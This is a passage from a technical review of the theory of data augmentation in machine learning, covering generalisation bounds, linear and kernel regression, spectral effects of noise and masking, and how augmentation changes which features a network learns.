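*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) approaches the same question with PAC-Bayes bounds. These apply to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ over functions, where $Q$ may depend on the data. The bound grows with the training loss and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and a distribution $P$ fixed before seeing the data. The usual proof assumes independent examples, but transformed copies of an example are not independent. The paper proves that a standard bound still holds when the augmented risk replaces the empirical risk.

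The bound with augmentation is valid, but no tighter than the one without it. A tighter bound for augmentation exists, but it is infeasible to compute. Averaging the model's outputs over the group does tighten the bound, at least in theory. Many different functions have the same orbit average, so averaging brings $Q$ and $P$ closer together. In a linear regression where the order of the $k$ inputs does not matter, averaging replaces $k$ separate weights with one shared weight, which shrinks one part of the divergence between $Q$ and $P$ by a factor of $k$.

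They conclude that averaging outputs is better than augmentation, which is better than doing neither. The advantage of averaging a fixed model's outputs holds for any convex loss, not just squared loss. But ordinary and augmented training produce different functions, so this result does not show whether averaging after ordinary training is better than augmenting during training.

### Linear and kernel models

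Suppose a linear regression has $d$ independent standard normal inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the group reorders the inputs. Suppose also that the true weights are invariant, so they lie in a subspace of dimension $r$. With $n > d+1$ examples, ordinary least squares has an expected excess risk of $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) showed that averaging the fitted model over the group removes the errors outside the invariant subspace, which leaves a risk of $\sigma^2 r/(n-d-1)$.

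Augmentation lowers the excess risk more than averaging the fitted model afterwards. Lyle and colleagues prove that for a linear model with a strictly convex loss, the minimiser of the augmented risk is exactly invariant. Augmented training therefore fits only $r$ free weights, and its excess risk is $\sigma^2 r/(n-r-1)$. With 100 inputs, a symmetry that reverses their order, 200 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the excess risk is 1.01 for ordinary least squares, 0.51 with averaging afterwards and 0.34 with augmentation.

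In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) found a larger difference for kernel methods, which fit a linear function of a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. They showed that augmenting over the whole group is equivalent to using a kernel with the invariance built in. For circular shifts of a $d$-dimensional input, this reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about $d$. Averaging the outputs of an ordinary kernel model after training did not significantly improve results.

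### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real data rarely have an exact symmetry. Suppose that the mean of $X$ in the earlier example is really 0.1, and the aim is still to estimate the mean of $x + x^2$. The correct answer is now 1.11, but averaging over $x$ and $-x$ discards the linear part and gives 1.01 on average. The squared bias is 0.01. The variance per example falls from 3.44 to 2.04, a saving of $1.4/n$ for a sample of $n$. Averaging therefore helps when

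$$\frac{1.4}{n} > 0.01,$$

that is, below 140 samples, and hurts above. With 20 samples it lowers the mean squared error from 0.172 to 0.112. With 1,000 it raises the error from 0.0034 to 0.0120.

The variance within orbits accounts for only 1.01 of the 1.40 reduction in variance. The rest arises because $f(TX)$, with a random sign, has a lower variance than $f(X)$. When the symmetry is not exact, $f(TX)$ could instead have a higher variance than $f(X)$.

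Chen and colleagues state the general trade-off in terms of the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. This is the smallest average distance that one has to move probability in order to turn one distribution into another. The bias from orbit averaging satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\bar f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X)\big| \le \mathbb{E}_T\,W_1\big(f(TX), f(X)\big).$$

In the example, the distance is 0 for the identity and 0.2 for the flip, so the average is 0.1, which equals the bias. Their bound on the change in mean squared error combines the reduction in variance with an allowance for this distance, but the allowance also depends on the largest value the estimator can take. Since $x + x^2$ is unbounded, the bound is uninformative, even though the exact change is easy to calculate.

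When the symmetry is inexact, the Rademacher bound for a trained model gains a term equal to $2\,\mathbb{E}_T W_1(X, TX)$ multiplied by a constant that limits how fast the loss can change with the input. The variance shrinks as $n$ grows, but this term does not, so the bound suggests that augmentation with an inexact symmetry is most useful for small datasets. However, the term is a worst case. Even if upside-down cats are rare, a flexible model that recognises cats in every orientation need not have any bias on upright ones.

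### Distance moved and information retained

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive a similar trade-off from information theory. They bound the expected difference between a model's loss on ordinary new examples and its loss on the transformed training examples. Let $S$ be the training set of $n$ examples $Z_i$, $\mathcal{T}$ the $K$ random transformations applied to each of them, and $W$ the trained parameters. Let $P_{\text{aug}}$ be the distribution of a transformed example. Then

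$$|\text{gap}| \le c\,\Big(\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{aug}})} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\,I(S;W)} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{K}\,I^{Z_i}(\mathcal{T};W)}\Big]\Big).$$

Here $c$ is half the range of the loss if the loss is bounded. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The superscript $Z_i$ means the example is given.

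- The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far augmentation shifts the data distribution. It is zero under exact symmetry, and like the Wasserstein term it does not shrink with more examples.
- $I(S;W)$ measures how much the trained parameters reveal about the training set when the model trains on the orbit-averaged loss. A model that memorises its examples has a high value.
- $I^{Z_i}(\mathcal{T};W)$ measures how much the parameters reveal about which transformations the program happened to draw. More transformations per example reduce this term, and applying the full group removes it.

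To connect these terms to the strength of the augmentation, Bouyahia and colleagues define the group diameter,

$$\Delta = \sup_z\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[d(z, Tz)\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance between examples. For each example one takes the average distance that a random transformation moves it, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. A group can thus contain a few drastic transformations and still have a small diameter if they are rare.

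If the data density changes smoothly along orbits and the augmented density stays above some positive level, the divergence is at most a constant times $\Delta$. If small changes to a transformed example also cause only small changes in the distribution of trained parameters, $\Delta$ limits the information about the transformations as well. Their abstract says that the diameter controls all three terms, but they give no explicit formula for $I(S;W)$. They prove only that orbit averaging cannot increase the information about an example when the distribution is exactly symmetric, and argue informally that larger movements should reduce it further.

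They work out every term for one simple case, estimating the mean of a normal distribution from examples with added normal noise. As the noise gets stronger, the estimate contains less information about each example, but the distribution shift grows without limit. In one dimension, if the noise has the same variance as the data, the shift term alone is about $0.44c$, or 22% of the largest possible loss. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the gap changes than for predicting its size.

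They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, with random rotations and shifts. A single strength setting $s$ controlled both, allowing rotations of up to $10s$ degrees and shifts of up to a fraction $s$ of the image's width and height. They estimated the divergence with a classifier trained to tell original images from transformed ones, and the mutual information with a neural network. On both datasets, the estimated bound rose with the strength and followed the measured gap closely.

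These results support one side of the trade-off more than the other, because the distribution shift dominated the bound while the information terms stayed fairly stable as the strength increased. Bouyahia and colleagues also write that moderate augmentation reduced the information about the training examples and tightened the bound, which is hard to reconcile with a bound that rises consistently. A wider gap also does not necessarily mean a worse model. The gap compares ordinary test images with transformed training images, so it can widen simply because the transformed images are harder.

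### Estimators that are not averages

Even when augmentation reduces the variance of an average, it can increase the variance of an estimate calculated from that average. *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes* (Huang, Orbanz and Austern, 2022) shows this with ridge regression in two dimensions. Each input $v$ has two correlated coordinates, and the response $y$ is the input plus a little noise. To imitate cropping, the augmentation makes 50 copies of each example and sets one randomly chosen coordinate to zero in both the input and the response. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, augmentation reduced the spread of a plain average of the data but increased the spread of the ridge estimate.

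The variance argument fails here at its first step, because cropping is not a symmetry of the data. The original inputs almost never have a coordinate equal to zero. There is a further problem, which would remain even if the symmetry were exact. The ridge estimate is

$$\hat B = (A + \lambda I)^{-1} C,$$

where $A$ is the average of $vv^\top$ and $C$ is the average of $vy^\top$ over all the copies. The law of total variance applies to $A$ and $C$, which are averages, but not to the inverse.

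A rough calculation shows how cropping adds to the spread. If we ignore the noise and the correlation between coordinates, each diagonal entry of the estimate is $m/(m+\lambda)$, where $m$ is the average square of that coordinate. Cropping halves $m$ but leaves $\lambda$ the same, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. With $m$ near 1 and the simulation's $\lambda = 0.1$, this makes the entry about two-thirds more sensitive to chance variation in $m$.

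Huang and colleagues also give examples in which the symmetry is exact. One is the statistic $e^{-S^2}$, where $S$ is $\sqrt n$ times the average of the augmented data. If $S$ is normal with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the variance of the statistic is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4s^2}} - \frac{1}{1+2s^2}.$$

When $s^2$ is 100, the statistic is nearly always close to zero and its variance is 0.045. If augmentation halves $s^2$ to 50, larger values become more common and the variance rises to 0.061. They find the same pattern in one-dimensional ridge regression with an exact symmetry, where making the average of the squared inputs less variable can make the fitted model's risk more variable.

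For ridge regression with an exact symmetry and a fixed data distribution, this effect should disappear in large samples. The averages then vary so little that the estimate is almost a linear function of them, and the result of Chen and colleagues applies again. The effect persists for the statistic $e^{-S^2}$, because the factor $\sqrt n$ keeps the variation in $S$ the same at every sample size.

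## What augmentation does in models with more parameters than data

The variance formula of Chen and colleagues assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows. In an overparameterised linear model, with $p$ weights and $n < p$ examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit every label exactly, including its noise. Rademacher complexity doesn't help much here, because a class of functions that can fit any labels has a complexity close to the maximum. To explain augmentation in such models, we need to know which exact fit training selects and why that fit predicts well or badly.

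### When an exact fit generalises

Without augmentation, gradient descent started from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, as before. Whether this fit generalises depends on the covariance of the inputs, which is $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ when they have mean zero. Its eigenvalues $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_p$ are the variances of the data along $p$ perpendicular directions.

Suppose there are 100 training examples. One input direction has variance 100 and determines the label, apart from some noise. Another 10,000 directions have variance 0.01 each and are irrelevant to the label. The smallest-norm fit matches all 100 noisy labels but still recovers about 99% of the correct weight on the high-variance direction, because making the same predictions from the low-variance directions would take much larger weights. It fits the noise with small weights spread over the low-variance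 directions, and the contributions of these weights mostly cancel on a new input.

If all 10,001 directions instead have variance 1, the fit is still exact, but it recovers only about 1% of the correct weight because the relevant direction no longer has more variance than the others.

Lin and colleagues measure this difference with two effective ranks, which they take from earlier work on exact fits. Choose a number $k$ of leading directions to treat as strong, and let $c$ be the strength of any ridge penalty. Then

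$$\rho_k = \frac{c + \sum_{i>k} s_i}{n\,s_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(c + \sum_{i>k} s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k} s_i^2}.$$

The first rank, $\rho_k$, is the total variance in the weak directions plus the ridge penalty, divided by $n$ times the largest variance among those directions. The second, $R_k$, measures how many weak directions the noise is spread across. With no ridge penalty and equal variance in every weak direction, $R_k$ equals the number of weak directions.

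If $w^*$ are the true weights and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then, up to constant factors and under some conditions on the data,

$$\text{bias} \lesssim \sum_{i>k} s_i w_i^{*2} + (s_{k+1}\rho_k)^2 \sum_{i\le k} \frac{w_i^{*2}}{s_i}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \sigma^2\Big(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\Big).$$

In the first example, with $k=1$, the ranks are $\rho_1 = 100$ and $R_1 = 10{,}000$. The bias is about a ten-thousandth of the signal's variance, and the variance is about $0.02\sigma^2$. With only 200 weak directions, $R_1$ would be 200 and the variance about $0.5\sigma^2$. An exact fit therefore generalises when the eigenvalues drop sharply after the directions that carry the signal and many small eigenvalues follow.

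### How augmentation reshapes the spectrum

Suppose that the transformations leave each input unchanged on average, so $\mathbb{E}[Tx] = x$. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $C$ be the augmentation covariance averaged over the training examples. The exact decomposition for squared loss then gives

$$n R_{\text{aug}}(w) = \|Xw - y\|^2 + n\,w^\top C w.$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives the augmented solution,

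$$\hat w = (X^\top X + nC)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

If $C$ is invertible, one can change variables to $v = C^{1/2}w$ and $\tilde X = XC^{-1/2}$. The objective becomes

$$\|\tilde X v - y\|^2 + n\|v\|^2.$$

This is ridge regression with strength $n$ on data whose covariance is $C^{-1/2}\Sigma C^{-1/2}$. When $C$ and $\Sigma$ have the same eigenvectors, augmentation in effect divides the data's variance in each direction by the variance that the transformations add there. We can then predict the bias and variance by substituting the new eigenvalues and $c = n$ into the two effective ranks. Lin and colleagues call this implicit spectral regularisation. Bishop's result for noise is the special case in which every direction gets the same penalty.

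The equivalence is approximate when $C$ depends on the training data, as it does for masking. Lin and colleagues show that the approximation error for masking is small compared with the bias and variance as long as $p$ is much smaller than $n^2$.

They calculate $C$ for several common augmentations. In the table below, masking and cutout rescale the surviving entries so that the average input stays the same.

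| Augmentation | Augmentation covariance $C$ | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ on every entry | $\tau^2 I$ | All weights equally |
| Random masking, which zeroes each entry with probability $\beta$ | $\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac1n\,\mathrm{diag}(X^\top X)$ | Each weight in proportion to its feature's second moment |
| Cutout, which zeroes $m$ consecutive entries out of $p$ | $\frac{p}{p-m}\cdot\frac1n\,M\odot X^\top X$ | The same as masking, plus terms for pairs of entries |

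For cutout, $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and $M_{ij} = \frac{m}{p} - \frac{\min(d_{ij},\,m)}{p-m}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between entries $i$ and $j$ and the window wraps around at the ends. (The printed formula has a small error at distance $m-1$.) The diagonal terms are the same as for masking with $\beta = m/p$. Lin and colleagues prove that cutout with small windows and masking have the same error up to constant factors.

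### Noise or masking: an example

Take two features that are orthogonal in the training sample, with second moments 100 and 1. Augmentation multiplies each least-squares coefficient by $s_i/(s_i + C_{ii})$:

- With noise of variance 1, the factors are $100/101 \approx 0.99$ and $1/2 = 0.5$.
- With masking of half the entries, $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the factors are $100/200 = 0.5$ and $1/2 = 0.5$.

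Adding noise works better than masking when the strong feature carries the signal. Masking halves the feature's coefficient, which loses a quarter of the signal's variance in that feature, while noise loses only about 0.01%. On the weak feature, both lose a quarter.

Masking is better when the strong feature is nearly irrelevant, as the overall brightness of a photograph may be. Its variance is $0.50\sigma^2/n$, against $1.23\sigma^2/n$ for noise. With bias included, masking has the lower error only if the strong feature accounts for less than about $2.9\sigma^2/n$ of the variance in the labels. Noise could also halve the strong coefficient, but only with a variance of 100, which would leave the weak feature with only 1% of its coefficient.

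The difference is much larger when there are more features than examples. Suppose each direction in the earlier example, with one strong direction and 10,000 weak ones, is a separate feature. Adding noise of variance 1 leaves about 98% of the correct weight on the strong feature, while masking half the entries leaves about 1%. After the change of variables, every feature has the same variance, so masking has turned the favourable spectrum into the flat one. Lin and colleagues call this "isotropizing" the data and consider it the main way masking harms overparameterised regression.

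One remedy is to mask irrelevant features more often than relevant ones. In a simulation with 128 features, Lin and colleagues masked the irrelevant features with probability 0.2 and varied the probability for the single relevant feature. Masking the relevant feature less reduced the bias and hardly changed the variance. In another simulation, with decaying eigenvalues, masking the low-variance features more worked better. Both strategies require some knowledge of which features carry the signal.

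They also designed a new augmentation, which rotates an input by a fixed angle in many random planes. Its covariance is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X)\,I - X^\top X$, so it penalises all directions almost equally unless a few dominate the data. In regression simulations, the rotation did about as well as noise whose level had been carefully tuned, and it needed less tuning because it worked over a wide range of angles.

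### Regression and classification

Shrinking the weights matters less for classification. A two-class linear classifier uses only the sign of $w^\top x$, so halving every weight changes none of its decisions. In the two-feature example, masking would not change a classifier's decisions.

Lin and colleagues analyse classification when a single feature determines the label. Survival, SU, is the size of the trained weight on that feature. Contamination, CN, is the combined size of all the other weights. Both measure each weight in units of its feature's standard deviation. For Gaussian inputs, the error rate is

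$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}}.$$

The classification error is 25% at a ratio of 1 and about 3% at a ratio of 10. Regression needs weights of the right size, but classification needs only a high ratio. As the noise variance goes to infinity, all the weights go to zero, and a regression model predicts zero for every input. Even then, the classification error goes to zero as the sample grows if the eigenvalues decay quickly enough.

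Classification also tolerates augmentations that change the average input. If augmentation doubles every training input but test inputs stay the same, the trained weights are half as large as they should be, which halves regression predictions but doesn't change the predicted classes. More generally, Lin and colleagues show that the average transformation only has to preserve the sign of the relevant feature, even if individual copies don't.

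Classification can still fail when irrelevant features greatly outnumber the examples. For the case with 10,000 weak features and noiseless class labels, a rough calculation gives an error rate of about 1% when the augmentation adds unit-variance noise and 47% when it uses masking. With masking, survival is about 0.01 and contamination about 0.1, so the combined effect of the irrelevant weights outweighs the signal even though each weight is tiny.

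### Model size and symmetry

Lowering $\beta$ can make the bias from masking small when there are far fewer features than examples, but the bias stays large for every $\beta$ when there are far more. The variance vanishes in both cases. When the numbers of features and examples are close, augmentation is often useful because the fit without it has very high variance. In simulations with twice as many features as examples, noise, masking and random rotation all improved both regression and classification.

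In contrast to Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues argue that symmetric augmentations can also generalise poorly in overparameterised models. Their example replaces a Gaussian input $x$ with $(x + x')/\sqrt2$, where $x'$ is an independent draw from the same distribution. The inputs keep their distribution, and the reshaped spectrum is flat. But the augmented input keeps the label of $x$, so the transformation does not preserve the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which Chen and colleagues require. The example shows that symmetry of the inputs is not enough, but not that a true symmetry of the task does harm. If the true weights are invariant under a group, the variance penalty on them is zero.

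Very weak augmentation can have a large effect in an overparameterised model. As its strength goes to zero, the solution approaches the exact fit that minimises $w^\top C_\infty w$, where $C_\infty$ is the limit of $C$ divided by the strength. For Gaussian noise, this is the ordinary smallest-norm fit. For masking, it is the fit that minimises $\sum_i s_i w_i^2$, and it puts more weight on low-variance features. The earlier example with jitter on one coordinate showed the same effect, and Lin and colleagues also found a gap between very weak augmentation and none in simulations.

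### Fresh and precomputed transformations

In Hagiwara's experiments, overparameterised models fitted noise that was fixed before training. Lin and colleagues found a related problem with stored copies. They simulated regression with 128 features of equal variance and increased the number of training examples. The error of ordinary least squares peaked near 128 examples, where an exact fit is only just possible and requires very large weights. This rise and fall in error is part of the pattern known as double descent.

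With $K$ precomputed copies per example, the peak moved to about $128/K$ examples, where the total number of copies is 128. Four copies each of 32 examples therefore put the model near the peak, although 32 examples without augmentation would be well away from it. The peak shrank as $K$ increased and almost disappeared for $K$ above 8. With fresh transformations there was no peak, and the error fell steadily with more examples.

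The formula for $\hat w$ explains the fresh case, because the penalty keeps the weights from becoming very large. Lin and colleagues have no proof for the precomputed case, but they suggest that the copies act as extra training points.

### Directions missing from the sample

In the cases so far, augmentation has only shrunk weights. When there are more features than examples, augmentation can also supply information, because the training inputs span only part of the input space. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* gives a small example. Every training input has the form $(a, b, 0)$, and the true weights are $(1, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the label is $a - b/2$. The third coordinate is always zero, so the data contain no information about its weight, and the smallest-norm fit sets that weight to zero.

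Rotating the last two coordinates by 90 degrees turns $(a, b, 0)$ into $(a, 0, -b)$. The true weights give both inputs the label $a - b/2$. A model that fits both the original and the rotated inputs must therefore give the third coordinate its true weight, $\tfrac12$. The new information comes from the designer's knowledge that the rotation does not change the label.

The general theorem concerns ridge regression with ridge strength $\lambda$. Let $z$ be the part of a transformed example that lies outside the span of the training inputs. Adding $z$, with a label inferred from the existing data, reduces the squared error of the weights by about $2(z^\top w^*)^2/(\lambda n)$ if the signal in $z$ is large enough compared with the label noise. The benefit grows with how much the new direction contributes to the label. The theorem does not cover adding the transformed example itself, which can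 raise the error even when its label is correct. Mixup can help only by regularising, because a weighted average of two inputs stays in their span and so adds no new directions.

In this theory, choosing at random among several transformations gives an expected benefit equal to the average of their separate benefits. The paper therefore tries to choose better ones by making several transformed versions of each image and training on those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-100, with a wide residual network, this raised accuracy by 1.24 percentage points over RandAugment, which picks transformations at random. High loss is an imperfect guide, because a transformation can also raise the loss by making the image's label wrong.

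### An exact error formula for frozen features

Lin and colleagues' bounds omit constant factors, and their main theorems assume that the model class contains the true function. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, derive a formula for the generalisation error that becomes exact as the sample grows, provided that the number of features grows at most in proportion to the sample size. Their model is $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a network with random or frozen weights and training adjusts only the last layer, $w$. The true function may depend on different features, and the augmentation may change the average input and the label.

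Let $\mu$ be the average of $\phi(Tx)$ over the transformations of an example and $\bar y$ the average of its transformed labels. Training minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the ordinary squared loss plus $\alpha$ times the augmented loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$. After regrouping the terms of their formula, the test error approaches

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] + \mathbb{E}\big[(r, \bar r)\,D\,(r, \bar r)^\top\big], \qquad r = y - \bar w^\top\phi(x), \quad \bar r = \bar y - \bar w^\top\mu.$$

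Here $\bar w$ is a fixed vector that approximates the average trained weights. The first term is its error on new data, which consists of bias and label noise. The second term is the variance due to the particular training sample, and it depends on the errors on both original and averaged transformed examples. With $\Phi = (\phi(x), \mu)$ and $\Psi = (y, \bar y)$,

$$\bar w = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi B\Phi^\top] + \alpha C + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi B\Psi^\top] + \alpha\,\Omega\big).$$

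In this formula, $C$ is the expected augmentation covariance of the features, and $\Omega$ is the expected covariance between an example's transformed features and its transformed label. If the augmentation doesn't change the labels, $\Omega = 0$.

The two-by-two matrices $B$ and $D$ correct for the limited sample size. Let $W = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{1-\alpha}, \sqrt\alpha)$, let $\Phi_a$ be column $a$ of $\Phi$, and let $S_{ab} = \mathbb{E}[\Phi_a\Phi_b^\top]$, with $\Sigma = S_{11}$. Let $Q$ be the inverse of the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i \Phi_i W^2\Phi_i^\top + \alpha C_n + \lambda I$, where $\Phi_i$ now belongs to example $i$ and $C_n$ is the sample version of $C$. Then

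$$B = W\big(I + \tfrac1n WAW\big)^{-1}W, \qquad D = \tfrac1n\,BGB,$$

where $A_{ab} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(S_{ab}Q)$ and $G_{ab} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(S_{ab}Q\Sigma Q)$.

The formula is simpler when the model uses the true features and the augmentation preserves labels and average features. Then $r = \bar r$, and the test error is

$$(1+\delta)\big[(\bar w - w^*)^\top\Sigma(\bar w - w^*) + \sigma^2\big],$$

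where $\delta$ is the sum of the entries of $D$. In this case augmentation can beat ordinary ridge regression if it varies the features mainly in directions that carry little signal. If it varies the directions that carry the signal too strongly, the extra bias can outweigh the reduction in variance. This is the same trade-off as in the two-feature example.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the difference between the formula and the actual error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound on this difference loosens quickly as the ridge penalty weakens, since dividing $\lambda$ by 10 multiplies the bound's main term by about 30,000. In simulations, the formula was much more accurate than the bound guarantees and closely matched the measured errors for $\lambda$ of 0.01 and above.

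Morisset and colleagues also used simulations to separate bias from variance. One random network generated the labels, a different random network supplied the features, and the augmentation replaced random entries of the input with noise. Augmentation reduced the variance and lowered the test error for every ridge penalty between 0.01 and 1. The bias stayed about the same until the augmentation became unrealistically strong, probably because the model could not represent the true function even without augmentation, so the extra bias from augmentation was small by comparison.

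They found a similar pattern on MNIST, where the task was to predict the central 5 by 5 pixels of a digit from the other 759. Noise, masking and a mixture of the two all improved on ridge regression when training images were scarce. The gain came mostly from lower variance, while bias increased to a limited extent. But the ridge penalty was fixed at 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have achieved part of the gain without augmentation.

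The formula is not yet a practical test of whether an augmentation will help, because a practitioner would have to estimate quantities such as the covariance of the whole data distribution and its relation to the labels. Morisset and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a usable criterion to future work.

### Logistic regression

The results for regression use squared loss. In *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025) study logistic regression with a fixed number of transformed copies per example, when the number of features grows in proportion to the sample size. They prove that, under technical conditions, the limits of the training loss and the test error depend on the distribution of the inputs only through its means and covariances, including the covariances between copies of the same example. Because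 of this property, called universality, one can replace the augmented inputs with Gaussian vectors that have the same covariances, and study or simulate this simpler problem.

They used this method to simulate 200 examples with 500 features, arranged in groups whose members were interchangeable. Randomly permuting all the features within each group lowered the test error substantially, and more copies lowered it further. Permuting only 80% of the features barely improved on using no augmentation.

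In another simulation, most features were irrelevant. Randomly zeroing features or flipping their signs, without using any knowledge of which were irrelevant, made no visible difference. Zeroing helped when some irrelevant features were known in advance and set to zero in every copy. Under universality, an augmentation can affect the limiting error only by changing the means and covariances, so making the copies look more varied is not enough by itself to change that error.

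### What fixed features leave out

In all of these models the features stay fixed and training only changes their weights. Lin and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to kernel methods and to very wide networks whose features barely change during training, but the augmentation covariance is harder to calculate for those models. They think the flattening of the spectrum may be specific to linear models with many features, and may not occur even in nonlinear kernel methods. The 47% error rate given above for masking is therefore not a prediction for an image classifier.

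In a deep network, the features change during training, and $\Sigma$ and $C$ change with them. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, the label is $|x|$, and the augmentation flips the sign of $x$ with probability one half, which leaves the label unchanged. A linear model $wx$ ends up with $w = 0$, because the average of $x$ and $-x$ is zero and the variance penalty is positive for any other weight. A small network can learn the feature $|x|$, which is the same for both copies, and then fit the labels exactly with no variance penalty. A theory that holds the features fixed cannot explain how the network learns $|x|$.

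## How augmentation changes which features a network learns

When a network learns its own features, gradient descent finds some sooner than others, and learning slows once those features fit the training data. With the logistic loss, each example contributes to the update in proportion to one minus the probability that the network gives its true label. This factor is 0.5 when the network gives both labels equal probability and 0.01 when it gives the true label a probability of 0.99. If a few easy features soon bring every training example to 0.99, almost no gradient remains for learning other features.

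Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that augmentation helps by changing how easy each feature is to learn. They give the example of a network that detects cows. Most photographs of cows contain grass, and most cows in a given training set may face right. A network can fit these photographs by detecting grass and right-facing cows and memorising the few exceptions. Blurring the photographs weakens the grass texture, and flipping them makes the two orientations equally common.

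### Common features, rare features and noise

To prove that this can happen, Shen and colleagues adapt a "multi-view" data model, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced to study ensembles of networks. In such a model, each class has several features, and any one of them is enough to identify it. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and an input consists of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers:

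- One patch contains a feature, $y v_k$, where $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Feature $k$ appears in a fraction $\rho_k$ of the examples. One feature is common and the others are rare.
- Another patch contains Gaussian noise $\xi$ of length about $\sigma_\xi$, which is greater than 1. The noise is different in every example and unrelated to the label.
- The remaining patches contain weak copies of features with the wrong sign.

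The network is a two-layer convolutional network. It applies each filter $w_c$ to every patch and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = \sum_c\sum_p \psi(w_c^\top x_p).$$

For inputs between −1 and 1, $\psi(z)$ is $|z|^q/q$ with the sign of $z$, where $q \ge 3$, and outside that range it is a straight line. The power suppresses weak inputs. If 100 patches each contain a wrong-sign feature of strength 0.02, their total strength is 2, which outweighs a true feature of strength 1 in a linear model. With $q = 3$, cubing each strength reduces that total to 0.0008 and leaves the true feature at 1.

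### Why the plain network memorises noise

The argument compares how long the network takes to learn a feature with how long it takes to memorise an example's noise.

1. The initial weights are random, with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The network is therefore undecided about every example, and all examples contribute equally to the update.
2. Let $g = w_c^\top v_k$ be a filter's response to feature $k$. Every example with that feature increases the response, so
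$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho_k\, g^{q-1}.$$
3. Let $h$ be the filter's response to the noise in one example, multiplied by the label. Only that example increases $h$ appreciably, but the noise vector is long, so
$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{2n}\, h^{q-1}.$$
4. The responses start near $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_0\sigma_\xi$. Up to constants, they reach 1 after times
$$t_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{1}{\rho_k\,\sigma_0^{q-2}}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{n}{\sigma_\xi^q\,\sigma_0^{q-2}}.$$
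5. The network learns the feature first if $n\rho_k$, the number of examples that contain it, is well above $\sigma_\xi^q$. Otherwise it memorises the noise in those examples first. It then fits them confidently, the gradient shrinks, and the feature remains unlearned.

Suppose $q = 3$, $\sigma_\xi = 4$, and 980 of 1,000 examples have one feature while the remaining 20 have the other. In units of $1/\sigma_0$, the two equations give a time of about 2 for the common feature, 31 for the noise and 100 for the rare feature. The network therefore learns the common feature and memorises the 20 examples that lack it.

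The augmentation in this model permutes the features. It turns each example into $K$ versions, one for each feature, and scrambles the noise so that it is almost unrelated across versions. Every feature now appears in $n$ of the $nK$ examples, so the condition for learning it becomes $n \gg \sigma_\xi^q$. In the example, both features now take about 4 units of time to learn, and the noise takes about 62.

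Shen and colleagues prove both outcomes under further conditions. When the network trained without augmentation first fits all its training examples, its error on new data is at least about half the total frequency of the rare features, because it can only guess on examples with those features. If half of all examples have rare features, the error is at least about 25%. With augmentation, the error is close to zero. They also show that a linear model starts to memorise noise only at higher noise levels than the network does, so augmentation helps the network over a wider range of noise levels.

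### Experiments with shifted and unbalanced features

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a row of random pixels to some of the training photographs, in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. The test photographs had no such row. Shifting only the row by up to two pixels in each epoch improved test accuracy, even when its position still indicated the class. This is good evidence for their account, because the rest of the photograph stayed the same, so the shifts taught the network nothing new about cats or dogs. Random crops, which shift the whole image, could raise accuracy further.

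A second experiment trained a convolutional network on a synthetic dataset in which the feature could appear at any of 15 positions. Unless the noise was very strong, adding correctly labelled examples with the feature always at the same position did not improve accuracy on a balanced test set, and sometimes lowered it. One might have expected a convolutional network to transfer what it learned at one position to the others.

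Shen and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, training on 25,000 photographs with one fixed augmented copy each gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 50,000 different photographs. They consider one copy per image too few to teach an invariance. This argument is weaker, because a network could learn an approximate invariance from all 25,000 pairs together.

### Removing and mixing features

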